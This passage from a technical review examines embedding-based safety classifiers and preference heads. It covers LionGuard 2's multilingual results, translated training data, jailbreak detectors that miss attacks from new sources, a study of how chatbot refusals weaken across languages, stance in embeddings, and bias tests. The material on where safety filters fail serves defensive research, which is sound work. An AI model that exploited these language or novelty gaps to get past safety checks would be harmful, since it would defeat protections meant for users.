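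BGE-M3 came last on the internal test, 14 points behind OpenAI's model, and was 36 points behind it on Singlish. It seems particularly weak on Singlish, as the head scored 11 points higher on Chinese and Malay even though most of its training texts were Singlish. This is probably because translation replaces local slang with standard words, which BGE-M3 represents better.

Tan and colleagues conjecture that OpenAI's longer vectors capture finer distinctions of meaning. Results from the other encoders give this little support. Cohere's newer model has vectors 50% longer than its older model's but scored lower on every test, and the three encoders with 1,024-number vectors range from 44.6 to 64.2 on Singlish. OpenAI's model also differs from the rest in its training data and probably in its size. OpenAI's software can return shorter vectors, so training the head on 1,024-number vectors from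 the same model would test the conjecture directly, but Tan and colleagues don't report doing this.

The fixed threshold of 0.5 may also exaggerate the gaps. When only 13% of the training texts are unsafe, a head that can't separate the classes well will rarely give a probability above 0.5, so its recall will be low. A lower threshold might have raised BGE-M3's F1, but probably not by 36 points.

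OpenAI can change or withdraw its model, which would force GovTech to embed its data again and retrain the head. GovTech Singapore's *LionGuard* page now lists two alternatives, without accuracy figures for either. LionGuard 2.1 uses Google's Gemini embeddings, and LionGuard 2 Lite uses EmbeddingGemma-300m, the predecessor of EmbeddingGemma 2. According to Google's *EmbeddingGemma model overview*, EmbeddingGemma-300m is an open model that gives at most 768 numbers per text and runs on the user's own hardware. GovTech's *LionGuard 2* collection on Hugging Face lists 849,000 parameters for the full-size heads and 259,000 for Lite. The difference in parameters matches a first layer of 256 units, so a head of this design for BGE-M3 would have about 325,000 parameters.

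### Languages with almost no training text

Nearly all the Chinese, Malay and Tamil in LionGuard 2's training data consists of words inside Singlish comments. Even so, it scored 87.8 and 78.4 on RabakBench's Chinese and Malay sets, though it is unclear which score belongs to which language. In both languages, it beat the four commercial filters and two versions of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier. In Tamil it scored 66.6, behind Google's commercial filter at 73.4.

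Native speakers also wrote 391 test cases, including near misses and harmless requests that contain alarming words. The scores are weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores for safe and unsafe texts in proportion to their numbers. Most cases are unsafe, so the last row gives the score of a filter that flags everything.

| | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe cases | 98 of 117 | 139 of 166 | 72 of 108 |
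| LionGuard 2 | 85.0 | 81.4 | 41.1 |
| Flagging every text | 76.4 | 76.3 | 53.3 |

The classifier head is useful in Chinese and Malay, but in Tamil it did worse than flagging everything. Tan and colleagues call its Tamil performance "moderate", which overstates it.

One remedy is to translate the training data. Tan and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to translate the Singlish comments into Malay and Tamil, then tested the retrained heads on three Tamil benchmarks.

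| Training texts | RabakBench | SGHateCheck | SGToxicGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singlish and 15% English (final version) | 66.5 | 64.5 | 71.5 |
| Singlish only | 50.9 | 45.6 | 30.0 |
| Singlish with Malay and Tamil translations | 23.1 | 36.5 | 23.1 |
| Tamil translations only | 21.2 | 21.3 | 9.2 |

The translations made the head worse in the language they were meant to help. After reading samples, the team suspected that GPT-4o-mini had softened the abuse or misunderstood it. If a toned-down comment keeps its "unsafe" label, the head is trained on a mislabeled example.

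The ordinary English texts, however, seem to have helped with Tamil, where the final version beat the Singlish-only head by 16 to 42 points. Across all the team's tests, they raised the average score only 1.2 points above the 80.3 achieved with Singaporean comments alone, while a head trained only on the English texts averaged 45.3. Local data therefore accounts for most of the performance, but the average can hide how much the English texts help a language with little data.

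Translating only the harmful examples causes a different problem, because the classifier can learn to treat a language or script as a sign of harm. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an early version of a multilingual classifier that had seen non-Latin scripts only in harmful texts. This version flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as harmful with near certainty. The developers fixed this by balancing safe and harmful examples within each language. A head on frozen embeddings could learn the same shortcut, because multilingual embeddings still carry some information about a text's language.

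### What closeness between languages guarantees

A head can work in a language it wasn't trained on because multilingual encoders such as BGE-M3 place a text near its translation. For a linear head with weights $w$ and embeddings of length 1, the similarity between a text $x$ and its translation $x'$ limits how far their scores can differ:

$$|w \cdot e(x) - w \cdot e(x')| \;\le\; \lVert w \rVert \sqrt{2 - 2\cos(e(x), e(x'))}$$

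If the similarity is 1, the two scores are identical, but at lower values the guarantee is weak. Tan and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.64 between English sentences and their Tamil translations in BGE-M3. At that similarity the square root is 0.85, compared with 1.41 for two unrelated vectors at right angles.

Below that limit, whether the head flags a translation depends on the direction in which the two vectors differ. In an invented example, each embedding has three numbers, for topic, language and harm, and the head flags a text when the third number is above 0.3. An English insult has the embedding (0.8, 0, 0.6). One encoder gives its translation the embedding (1, 0, 0), which has a similarity of 0.80 to the original, and the head misses it. Another encoder gives the translation (0, 0.8, 0.6), which has a similarity of 0.36, and the head catches it.

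The measurements by Tan and colleagues fit this picture.

| Encoder | English–Tamil similarity | Singlish F1 | Tamil F1 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowflake arctic-embed-l-v2.0 | 0.74 | 44.6 | 41.7 | 2.9 |
| Cohere embed-multilingual-v3.0 | 0.70 | 64.2 | 56.4 | 7.8 |
| BGE-M3 | 0.64 | 51.9 | 51.0 | 0.9 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | below 0.64 | 88.1 | 66.6 | 21.5 |
| Cohere embed-v4.0 | 0.35 | 61.1 | 3.8 | 57.3 |

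Encoders that place translations closer together tend to lose less performance from Singlish to Tamil, but they don't perform better overall. Snowflake's encoder places translations closest together but has the second-worst Tamil score, because its classifier head was already poor on Singlish. OpenAI's model loses 21.5 points from Singlish to Tamil and still scores highest in Tamil. With five encoders, this pattern is only suggestive, and a head that scores 45 on Singlish has less room to fall. Some encoders also give fairly high similarities to unrelated texts, so a fair comparison would subtract that baseline, which Tan and colleagues don't report. Similarity between translations can rule out an encoder like Cohere's newer model for Tamil, but choosing among the others requires labelled examples in each language.

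### Classifiers with fine-tuned encoders

In a pilot test on 31,000 Singlish sentences, Tan and colleagues compared their frozen arrangement with two fine-tuned models.

| Model | Internal test | Singlish | Hardware and training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head on frozen OpenAI embeddings | 82.9 | 85.8 | Ordinary processor, 60 seconds |
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) with LoRA | 82.1 | 89.8 | A100 graphics processor, 16 hours |
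| Snowflake arctic-embed-l-v2.0, fine-tuned | 74.1 | 67.3 | T4 graphics processor, 3 hours |

Fine-tuned Llama Guard was 4 points better on Singlish and about equal on the internal test. Without fine-tuning, it scored only 55.2 on Singlish, so local training data mattered far more than the choice between freezing and fine-tuning. Snowflake's encoder scored 44.6 on Singlish when frozen and 67.3 when fine-tuned. The training data differed somewhat between those two runs, but a gap this large suggests that fine-tuning could also help BGE-M3 substantially. Even when fine-tuned, Snowflake's encoder scored well below the frozen OpenAI model.

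Other developers fine-tune a multilingual encoder and rely on translated data. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) fine-tuned all the parameters of XLM-RoBERTa, the model BGE-M3 also starts from. To choose training languages, they translated a set of prompts into 100 languages, averaged XLM-RoBERTa's embeddings for each language, and sorted the languages into eight clusters. They chose one or two widely used languages from each cluster, 13 in all, and trained on 30,000 labelled English texts and their translations.

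The larger CREST model averaged between 82.6 and 86.3 in eleven languages outside its training data, compared with 86.3 in English. However, three of the six tests behind these averages contain only harmful prompts, so a filter that flagged everything would score 100 on them. JBB-Behaviors is more informative because half of its requests are harmless. Flagging everything would score 66.7 there, while CREST scored from 68.6 in Thai to 77.9 in Galician. CREST transfers to new languages, but the averages overstate how well it distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

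Bansal and Mishra also measured how much the training language matters. A model trained only on Hindi averaged 86.3 on six languages of the Indian cluster, and one trained only on Chinese averaged 82.7. On six East and Southeast Asian languages, the Chinese model did only slightly better than the Hindi one (85.8 against 85.1). For Sindhi, training on Hindi worked slightly better than training on Sindhi (86.1 against 85.6), perhaps because the translations into Sindhi were worse.

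Differences between the two studies may partly explain why translated data seems to have worked for CREST and failed for LionGuard 2. CREST's training texts are chatbot prompts and responses, which are easier to translate than forum slang, and Bansal and Mishra used stronger translation systems. CREST's main non-English tests are also machine translations, so they favor models that handle translated text well. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, which people wrote directly, the larger CREST model scored 56.8, while DuoGuard, another small multilingual classifier, scored 76.6.

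*Opir* is further evidence that translation alone isn't enough. Stepanov and Smechov (2026) fine-tune encoders that take a text and a list of candidate harm labels as input. Users can change the list without retraining, but each new list requires another pass through the encoder. They trained the multilingual versions on data translated into 23 languages. On the prompts in the PolyGuard test set, which covers 17 languages, these versions scored 69.4 and 58.7 in macro F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe texts. PolyGuard's own larger model scored 90.7, though it had trained on similar data. Opir's large English model scored 81.2, higher than both multilingual versions.

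The cheapest classifiers use no encoder. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained standard classifiers on word and character frequencies to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. On attacks from sources in the training data, the best of these classifiers matched fine-tuned language models at about a fifth of the cost. The classifiers also handled deliberate misspellings well. However, they failed on attacks from new sources, rating most of them as safe with high confidence. This is a serious flaw in a system that passes only uncertain cases to a stronger model. A classifier that relies on word frequencies also cannot connect an English threat with the same threat in Tamil.

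### Why safety weakens across languages

The most careful study of causes deals with chatbots' refusals, not with separate classifiers. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, gave 315 prompts from a jailbreak dataset in ten languages to 61 configurations of commercial chat models, ten times each. They modelled the chance that model $j$ responds safely to prompt $i$ in language $L$ as

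$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big)$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the model's general safety and $\delta_{jL}$ is its adjustment for the language. The term $\beta_i$ is the prompt's difficulty in English, $\gamma_L$ is the extra difficulty of the language as a whole, and $\tau_{iL}$ is the extra difficulty of that prompt in that language. The factor $\alpha_i$ measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

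In 22 of the 61 configurations, including all the Grok and DeepSeek ones, the models failed most often in English, so the results do not support the view that safety simply declines as a language becomes rarer. Prompt-specific difficulties were most common in Javanese and Swahili and tended to involve physical subjects such as theft and weapons.

Poor translation explained only about 1% of the variation in $\tau$, but it caused some of the extreme cases, including one where "hot-wire a car" was translated as "warm a car". Native speakers examined 30 well-translated prompts with extreme values and found a cultural mismatch in 12, such as a reference to an American institution. Some of the apparent failures may not be failures, since a language model rated 45 of the 315 prompts as mostly harmless.

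If a safety head's errors divide in the same way, the two kinds need different remedies. When all scores in one language are too low, as with $\gamma$, a lower threshold for that language corrects them. An error confined to one kind of text in one language, as with $\tau$, requires better training examples or a better encoder, because changing the threshold would also change how other texts are classified.

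*One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) recommends a separate threshold for each language in multilingual classifiers that pass uncertain cases to human reviewers. It advises developers to set each threshold using only data from its language, and to report how many cases in each language go to reviewers. The method depends on identifying the language first, which is less reliable for languages with little data. The method is also hard to apply to Singlish, where one comment may contain several languages.

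## Whether embeddings record viewpoints or only topics

A preference head can reward or penalise an opinion only if the embedding records it. Contrastive training rewards relevance, and texts for and against the same policy can be equally relevant to a query. They share a topic but differ in stance, the position a text takes for or against a claim.

Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, used people's real votes to test how well embedding models handle this difference. They focus on online deliberation platforms such as Polis and Remesh, where participants write statements and vote on one another's. If an encoder placed each person's text near the statements that person agrees with, organisers could group people by opinion and predict their missing votes. They call this closeness preferential similarity. Developers mostly train embedding models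 for semantic similarity, which is closeness in subject and meaning.

### Opposite opinions in the same words

Blair and colleagues compare two texts, a distractor and a match, with an original that begins "It should be legal. Religion has no place in politics" and ends with a remark about freedom. The distractor reverses the opinion by changing "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place", and keeps every other word. The match is a differently worded argument that freedom requires laws without religious influence. In the embeddings from Sentence-T5-XL, a Google model, the distractor is closer to the original (cosine similarity 0.87) than the match is (0.82).

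Multilingual encoders can make the same mistake. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example with SONAR, a multilingual sentence encoder. Two long sentences about grant funding, identical except that one has "may" and the other "may very well", have a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of them raises the similarity to 0.98. This is only one pair, but it shows that a word that reverses the meaning of a long sentence can have little effect on its embedding.

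*Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (2026) reports a related pattern in news articles. It compares left-leaning and right-leaning articles using five embedding models, including BGE-large and Qwen3-Embedding-8B. With every model, articles from opposite sides were closer together when they shared a frame, or angle on the subject, than when they didn't.

In *Position*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind *Reusing Embeddings*, blame the training data, including similarity and inference datasets as well as retrieval pairs. Similarity datasets mostly reward models for recognising paraphrases. Inference datasets come closest to stance, because they label pairs of sentences as agreeing, contradicting or neither, but many of their examples are literal descriptions of simple scenes. In a pilot study on seven datasets of implied meaning, stance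 and social meaning, leading embedding models did only slightly better than a baseline that records which tokens occur, though they beat it by a large margin on standard classification tasks.

### Stance and wording in one score

Blair and colleagues assume that, for any one topic, stance occupies a small set of directions in the embedding, which they call the preference subspace $S$. Each embedding then splits into a part inside $S$ and a remainder that records wording, style and anything else that doesn't affect agreement. They call the remainder nuisance. Let $a$ be the embedding of a person's own text, $p$ that of a statement the person prefers and $n$ that of one the person likes less, all of length 1. The cosine margin between the two statements is

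$$\cos(a,p)-\cos(a,n) = \underbrace{a_S\cdot(p_S-n_S)}_{\Delta_S} + \underbrace{a_T\cdot(p_T-n_T)}_{\Delta_T}$$

where the subscript $T$ marks the remainder. Cosine similarity ranks the statements correctly when the sum is positive. The paper doesn't split the similarities in the "legal" example into these two parts, but the invented split below would produce them.

| | Stance part | Wording part | Cosine similarity |
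|---|---|---|---|
| Match | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Distractor | −0.06 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Margin | 0.12 | −0.17 | −0.05 |

The match scores 0.12 higher than the distractor on stance but 0.17 lower on wording, so cosine similarity ranks the distractor first. If wording counted half as much, the match would score 0.035 higher overall.

To model real agreement, Blair and colleagues use an ideal-point model, a standard tool for analysing legislators' votes. A person's utility for a statement $x$ falls with the squared distance between the two texts inside $S$:

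$$U(a,x) = -\lVert a_S - x_S\rVert^2$$

$$U(a,p)-U(a,n) = 2\Delta_S + \lVert n_S\rVert^2 - \lVert p_S\rVert^2$$

Compared with this model, cosine similarity adds a wording term unrelated to agreement and omits the last two terms, which measure how strongly each statement takes a side. Suppose $S$ has one direction, with a moderate at 0.2, a mild statement at 0.3 and a strong statement at 0.9. Multiplying the moderate's position by each statement's position gives a higher score to the strong statement (0.18) than to the mild one (0.06), although the mild one is much closer to the moderate's view.

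### Real votes and hard triplets

The tests use 11 datasets. Three are surveys in which people wrote opinions on abortion or chatbot personalisation and then rated AI-written statements. Another three come from Remesh and five from Polis, on subjects such as campus protests, Brexit and the minimum wage. All the datasets together contain 1,462 participants and 3,958 statements. Each test item is a triplet of a participant's own text and two statements that the participant rated differently. The score is pairwise accuracy, the percentage of triplets in which the participant's text is closer to the statement they rated higher.

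Cosine similarity predicts votes to some extent. With each of four encoders, participants' approval rate was 15 to 20 percentage points higher for the fifth of statements most similar to their own text than for the least similar fifth. But people who share an opinion often use the same words, so this difference could come from wording alone. To separate opinion from wording, Blair and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite real participants' texts into 875 hard triplets. Each triplet includes a distractor that reverses the stance in nearly the same words and a match that keeps the stance in new words.

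| Encoder | Real votes | Hard triplets | Real votes, after tuning | Hard triplets, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2 | 48.3 | 68.6 | 80.0 |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4 | 26.7 | 63.0 | 78.7 |
| BGE-large-en-v1.5 | 59.2 | 6.3 | 61.1 | 32.8 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 57.8 | 8.2 | 58.6 | 27.4 |

BGE-large's 6.3% is far below chance, so its errors are systematic. It ranked the reversed opinion first about 94 times in 100. Blair and colleagues' conclusion that the preference signal in real data comes almost entirely from wording and style is stronger than the test supports. In hard triplets, wording and stance conflict almost as much as they can, whereas in real votes they usually predict the same choice, and the test doesn't measure how much each contributes there.

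The averages also give every dataset equal weight, although the Polis conversation in Bowling Green supplies 93% of all triplets and four other Polis datasets each have only four to six people in the test set.

Blair and colleagues compared 25 embedding models on real votes. BGE-M3 was not one of them, but some multilingual models were, and they did no better than sentence-T5-XL. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large scored 62.9% and text-embedding-3-small 59.3%. Only the four encoders in the table, all English models, were tested on the hard triplets. BGE-large is the most closely related of the four to BGE-M3, so its result is a reason to distrust BGE-M3's cosine similarities on questions of opinion until someone measures them.

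### Tuning an encoder to follow stance

Blair and colleagues prove that hard triplets push training in the right direction. Suppose the wording part has an adjustable weight $\lambda$, so that cosine similarity has $\lambda = 1$ and a score based on stance alone has $\lambda = 0$. The average Bradley-Terry loss is

$$R(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+e^{-(\Delta_S+\lambda\Delta_T)}\right)\right]$$

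The theorem assumes that the wording margin $\Delta_T$ averages zero or less within every group of triplets that share the same stance parts, and less than zero in some of those groups. Under this assumption, every $\lambda$ with $0 \le \lambda < 1$ gives a lower loss than $\lambda = 1$.

The proof starts from the slope of the loss at $\lambda = 0$, which is the average of $\Delta_T$ multiplied by a negative number that depends only on the stance parts. Since $\Delta_T is negative on average, the slope is positive. The loss is convex in $\lambda$, so its slope can't decrease as $\lambda$ grows, and the loss must rise throughout the range from $\lambda = 0$ to $\lambda = 1$.

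For the triplet in the invented example, the loss is 0.718 at $\lambda = 1$, 0.676 at 0.5 and 0.635 at 0. It continues to fall when $\lambda$ is negative, reaching 0.559 at $\lambda = -1$, where the score favours a text for using different words. Training for too long on hard triplets would therefore replace a bias towards shared wording with a bias towards different wording, so Blair and colleagues stop early. The theorem describes a scoring rule in which a single parameter controls the effect of wording. Since an encoder has no such parameter, only experiments can show whether fine-tuning has the intended effect.

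The training triplets contain no text from the test datasets. Blair and colleagues collected 2,000 political and social issues and had Claude Sonnet 4 write five opinions on each, from strong support to strong opposition. GPT-4o then rewrote a sample of these opinions as matches and distractors. Training sentence-T5-XL with LoRA needed 750 triplets and 46 steps, and took less than 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

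The large gains on hard triplets overstate the benefit, because GPT-4o wrote both the training and test rewrites from the same prompt. Replacing its training triplets with ones written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 made almost no difference, so the encoder did not merely learn GPT-4o's habits. Real votes are still a better measure, and on those sentence-T5-XL gained 3.4 points. Averaged over the 442 people in the test sets, the gain was 2.0 points, and the tuned encoder did worse than the original for 31% of them.

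Much of the improvement comes from training on triplets in which stance and wording conflict. Blair and colleagues also trained on triplets in which the match reused the original's words and the distractor used new ones, as tends to happen in ordinary text. That version scored 67.0% on real votes and only 59.3% on hard triplets. The method also tolerates some bad labels. With 10% of the training triplets reversed, accuracy was 68.5% on real votes and 77.1% on hard triplets.

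BGE-large gained much less than sentence-T5-XL. After tuning, it still ranked the reversed opinion first in two-thirds of the hard triplets.

### Reading stance from frozen vectors

When participants have already voted on a topic, the encoder can stay frozen. Blair and colleagues learn a matrix $L$ that reduces each embedding to 20 numbers, then score a statement by its distance from the person's own text in the reduced space:

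$$\text{score}(a,x) = -\lVert L^{\top}a - L^{\top}x\rVert^2$$

They fit one matrix $L$ per topic to the participants' votes, using the Bradley-Terry loss. The only information the score uses about each person is the text that person wrote, whereas PerSPL and similar methods fit a head with separate weights for each user. For BGE-M3 vectors, each $L$ would have 20,480 entries.

| Method, all on sentence-T5-XL | Votes on the topic needed | Real votes | Hard triplets |
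|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity, original encoder | No | 65.2 | 48.3 |
| Cosine similarity, tuned encoder | No | 68.6 | 80.0 |
| Linear projection, frozen original encoder | Yes | 77.6 | 81.1 |
| Neural network, frozen original encoder | Yes | 73.5 | 66.5 |
| Linear projection, tuned encoder | Yes | 78.0 | 87.4 |

The linear projection overtook the tuned encoder after about 50 labelled triplets per topic and stopped improving at about 1,000. It reached 81.1% on hard triplets without being trained on any hard triplets. In the "legal" example, it gave the match a similarity of 0.99 and the distractor −0.74.

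A linear projection can only select and reweight information that is already in the vector, so the sentence-T5-XL embeddings must have contained stance. Cosine similarity didn't reveal it because wording affected the score more. Low accuracy from raw similarity is therefore poor evidence that a trained head, which can reweight the directions, will fail.

The projection may instead have learned which statements are popular. Blair and colleagues split the data by participant, so people in the training and test sets could vote on the same statements, and one of the abortion surveys has only five statements. Popularity may well explain some of the 77.6% on real votes, but it doesn't explain the results on the hard triplets. In those, the part of the score that depends only on the statement was small, and it slightly favoured the distractor in nine of the 11 datasets. The correct rankings came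 from the part that compares the statement with the person's own text.

The neural network scored 4 points lower than the linear projection on real votes and almost 15 points lower on hard triplets. Blair and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. The frozen vectors already separate stances along straight directions, so a nonlinear transformation can add little, and the network's extra flexibility lets it fit incidental patterns in the training votes. One such pattern is wording, which often agrees with stance in real data but always conflicts with it in hard triplets. This is consistent with the larger drop on hard triplets. The result applies to small sets of votes on a single topic and doesn't show that neural-network heads are worse in general.

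Fine-tuning the encoder before fitting the projection raised accuracy on hard triplets from 81.1% to 87.4% but barely changed accuracy on real votes. Fine-tuning is therefore hard to justify for a topic that already has votes, unless people who disagree about it often use the same words.

Blair and colleagues fitted projections only to sentence-T5-XL, which had the best cosine results of the untuned models. It is unknown whether BGE-M3's vectors hold as much information about stance.

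### Stance classifiers and political news

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) offers a test with other encoders. The study measures whether language models shift the opinion in a social media post when they polish it. The researchers built stance classifiers on five frozen embedding models with roughly 7 to 12 billion parameters each, including Qwen3-Embedding-8B. For each topic, they separately averaged the embeddings of texts in favour and texts against. A classifier assigns a new text to whichever average is closer by cosine similarity.

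This method works like a linear head, even though it uses cosine similarity. The difference between a text's similarities to the two averages has the same sign as a weighted sum of the numbers in its embedding, and the labelled examples determine the weights. Subtracting one average from the other cancels much of the effect of wording that both sides use.

The classifiers were right 87% to 90% of the time on single-sentence arguments and 84% to 86% on Twitter posts. Combining all five gave accuracies from 82% on feminism to 93% on cloning. These scores include texts that helped form the averages, so they may be slightly too high. The fairest check used abortion, the one topic in both datasets. Accuracy was 84.4% when averages from the arguments were used to classify the Twitter posts, and 83.2% in the reverse test.

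The results are evidence that stance can be read from the frozen vectors of retrieval-trained models. They are weaker evidence about BGE-M3, which is less than a tenth the size of these encoders. Tsirtsis and colleagues also instructed each encoder to classify the text's stance on the named topic, and BGE-M3 wasn't trained to follow such instructions. They didn't report accuracy without the instruction. Blair and colleagues found that two instruction-following encoders predicted real votes with almost the same accuracy whether the instruction was standard or about stance and values, so the labelled averages probably matter more than the instruction.

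Frozen embeddings do much worse at identifying the political leaning of news articles. In their paper on *PRISM*, a method unrelated to the ratings dataset of the same name, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a standard classifier on vectors from AnglE, a general-purpose embedding model. It reached 48.4% accuracy on NewsSpectrum, a collection of articles from 961 outlets. An encoder given an instruction about political bias did no better, at 47.9%.

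Their own method scored 86.1%. It groups news articles into topics and keeps the topics that outlets from different sides have covered. For each topic, a language model describes the typical left-wing and right-wing positions. A cross-encoder trained on the outlets' political ratings then scores an article paired with each description, and the difference between the two scores becomes one number in the article's new embedding. This number is negative for a left-leaning article, positive for a right-leaning one and zero if the topic is irrelevant.

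The 86.1% is hard to interpret because the labels record the leaning of the outlet, not of the article, so a model can score well by recognising an outlet's style. On BigNews, a collection from 13 outlets, the PRISM method scored 73.5%, AnglE 69.0%, and POLITICS, a model trained on BigNews, 85.7%. POLITICS scored only 51.3% on NewsSpectrum, which means much of what it had learned did not carry over. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that their embeddings may mix topic with stance.

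Even so, differences in the texts and methods may explain the gap between 48% for news and more than 80% for arguments and posts. News articles are longer and seldom state a position openly. Tsirtsis and colleagues also built separate averages for each topic, while the news classifier used one set of weights for all topics. Being on the left can mean supporting gun control and opposing the death penalty, and those two positions needn't lie in the same direction in the embedding. Blair and colleagues similarly found that, on real votes, separate projections for each topic did much better than one encoder tuned for all topics.

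This problem is harder for a general preference head, which usually learns one set of weights from comparisons on many topics. It may learn a broad preference for politeness or detail but miss a preference for one side of a particular debate. Separate heads for important topics, or a head that can combine topic and stance nonlinearly, might help, but none of these studies tested either approach on chatbot preferences.

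### Retrieving arguments for one side

Search engines use raw similarity, so they can't rely on a trained head to find stance. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (Sparacino, Toni and Dejl, 2026) tests embedding models with queries such as "Find statements rejecting" followed by a claim. A correct result must address that claim and take the requested side. The table shows results on arguments written by GPT-5, before and after the embedding models were fine-tuned with LoRA. Each search returned as many arguments as there were correct ones, and the figures are percentages of the returned arguments. The small remainder addressed the wrong claim and took the wrong side.

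| Encoder | Correct, before and after | Right claim but wrong side, before and after | Right side but wrong claim, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-Large | 48.0 → 68.6 | 29.2 → 3.2 | 12.6 → 27.1 |
| Instructor-XL | 54.1 → 71.5 | 32.8 → 4.5 | 7.5 → 22.7 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 62.8 → 84.9 | 28.9 → 1.5 | 5.6 → 12.9 |

Before tuning, about three in ten results were on the opposite side from the one specified in the query. Tuning nearly eliminated these errors but at least doubled the share of results about the wrong claim. Sparacino and colleagues call this topical collapse.

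To trace this, they deleted the query's words one at a time and measured how much the similarity changed. On another set of arguments, words in the claim accounted for 75% of the total change in the original Qwen3 model and 64% in the tuned one. The tuned encoder was more sensitive than the original to words such as "supporting" and "attacking" and less sensitive to the subject.

Sparacino and colleagues suggest the cause is that each training query came with an explicit wrong answer about the right claim, so they replaced two-thirds of these wrong answers with arguments about other claims. They also had Gemini 3.5 Flash write near-copies of correct arguments with the stance reversed. On a separate test set, these changes reduced Qwen3's wrong-claim results from 11.7% to 7.8%. BGE-Large's fell from 20.7% to 8.5%, but its wrong-side results nearly doubled to 23.2%. BGE-Large, the smaller encoder,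 seems unable to keep topic and stance apart when a single similarity score must reflect both.

Blair and colleagues could not have detected topical collapse, because all their triplets compare statements on one topic. A developer who tunes BGE-M3 on hard triplets should therefore check that it still separates topics, particularly if other heads use the same vectors. Training only a head on a frozen encoder avoids this risk.

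Reading the query and the argument together did not solve the problem either. Sparacino and colleagues passed search results to Qwen3-Reranker-8B, a cross-encoder, without further training. For results from the original Qwen3 encoder, reranking reduced the wrong-side share only from 39.7% to 38.5%. For results from the tuned encoder, it undid most of the improvement from tuning, lowering the share of correct results from 95% to 64.5% and raising the wrong-side share from 2% to 35.3%. Developers train rerankers for relevance too, so the model had not been taught to penalise contradictions. The cross-encoder in the PRISM news method did learn to separate political sides, from training labels that marked them.

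### Other languages and other people

The opinion data in these studies is almost entirely in English. A multilingual encoder might let a developer learn a projection from English votes and apply it to German or Tamil statements. This would work only if the embeddings of a statement and its translation match along the few directions that carry stance, and they can differ there even when their overall similarity is high. A direct test would fit the projection to votes in one language and measure its accuracy on hard triplets in another.

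The main results also don't show that distances mean the same thing for different people. Each triplet compares two statements for one participant, so accuracy can be high even if a distance of 0.5 means agreement for one person and disagreement for another. Blair and colleagues checked this partly with the survey ratings, which run from 0 to 6. In the two abortion surveys, the rank correlation between cosine similarity and rating, pooled across participants, was 0.42 to 0.44 for the original encoder and 0.63 to 0.72 after projection. In the chatbot survey, it rose only from 0.25 to 0.33. A platform that wanted to treat everyone within a fixed distance of a statement as a supporter would need better evidence.

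Some errors come from the participants' texts rather than the encoder. GPT-4o classified 913 mistakes by the tuned model and attributed 61% to similar wording and about 20% to texts that revealed too little about the person's views. For the short comments from Bowling Green, texts that revealed too little accounted for 73% of mistakes. No encoder can recover an opinion that the person didn't express, so a platform would have to ask people to write more.

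Blair and colleagues suggest using these embeddings to organise a debate and bring out a range of views. They warn against treating an embedding as a person's considered judgement or using it to make binding decisions. Even with votes on the topic, the frozen projection misorders more than one pair in five.

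## Stereotypes in embeddings and how they reach a preference score

Encoders learn associations between groups and roles from their training text. If that text mostly mentions nurses alongside women, the embedding of a sentence about a nurse may be closer to those of sentences about women than to those of sentences about men. A preference head trained on such embeddings might then score an answer differently depending on whether it contains "he" or "she". The effect also depends on the head's weights, so a biased encoder doesn't always lead to a biased score.

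### Measuring association

The best-known method is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced in 2017. The researcher picks two sets of target words, for example occupations stereotyped as female ($X$) and as male ($Y$), and two sets of attribute words, such as female terms ($A$) and male terms ($B$). The association of a target word $t$ is its average similarity to $A$ minus its average similarity to $B$:

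$$s(t) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\cos(t,a) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B}\cos(t,b)$$

The effect size compares the two sets of targets and divides by the standard deviation over all of them:

$$\text{effect size} = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in X}\, s(x) - \text{mean}_{y \in Y}\, s(y)}{\text{sd}_{t \in X \cup Y}\, s(t)}$$

Suppose the associations are 0.09 for "nurse", 0.05 for "librarian", −0.03 for "pilot" and −0.07 for "electrician". The means are 0.07 and −0.05, the standard deviation is 0.073, and the effect size is about 1.6. To check whether this could be chance, the test reassigns the target words to the two sets in other ways and counts how often the difference is at least as large. Four words can be split into two pairs in only six ways, so a real test needs longer lists.

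Dividing by the standard deviation makes encoders comparable even when their similarities cover different ranges, but it hides how large the association is. If all four numbers were ten times smaller, the effect size would still be 1.6.

In 2019, May and colleagues extended the method to sentences with the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which puts each word into a template such as "This is a nurse". This is closer to how people use models like BGE-M3, but, as Yadav notes in *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026), the templates are much shorter and more artificial than real documents. SEAT can also give different results from other tests, such as CrowS-Pairs, which checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotypical of two sentences. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2025) reports that multilingual BERT looked less biased than its English-only counterpart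 on CrowS-Pairs but more biased on SEAT.

### Tests on modern embedding models

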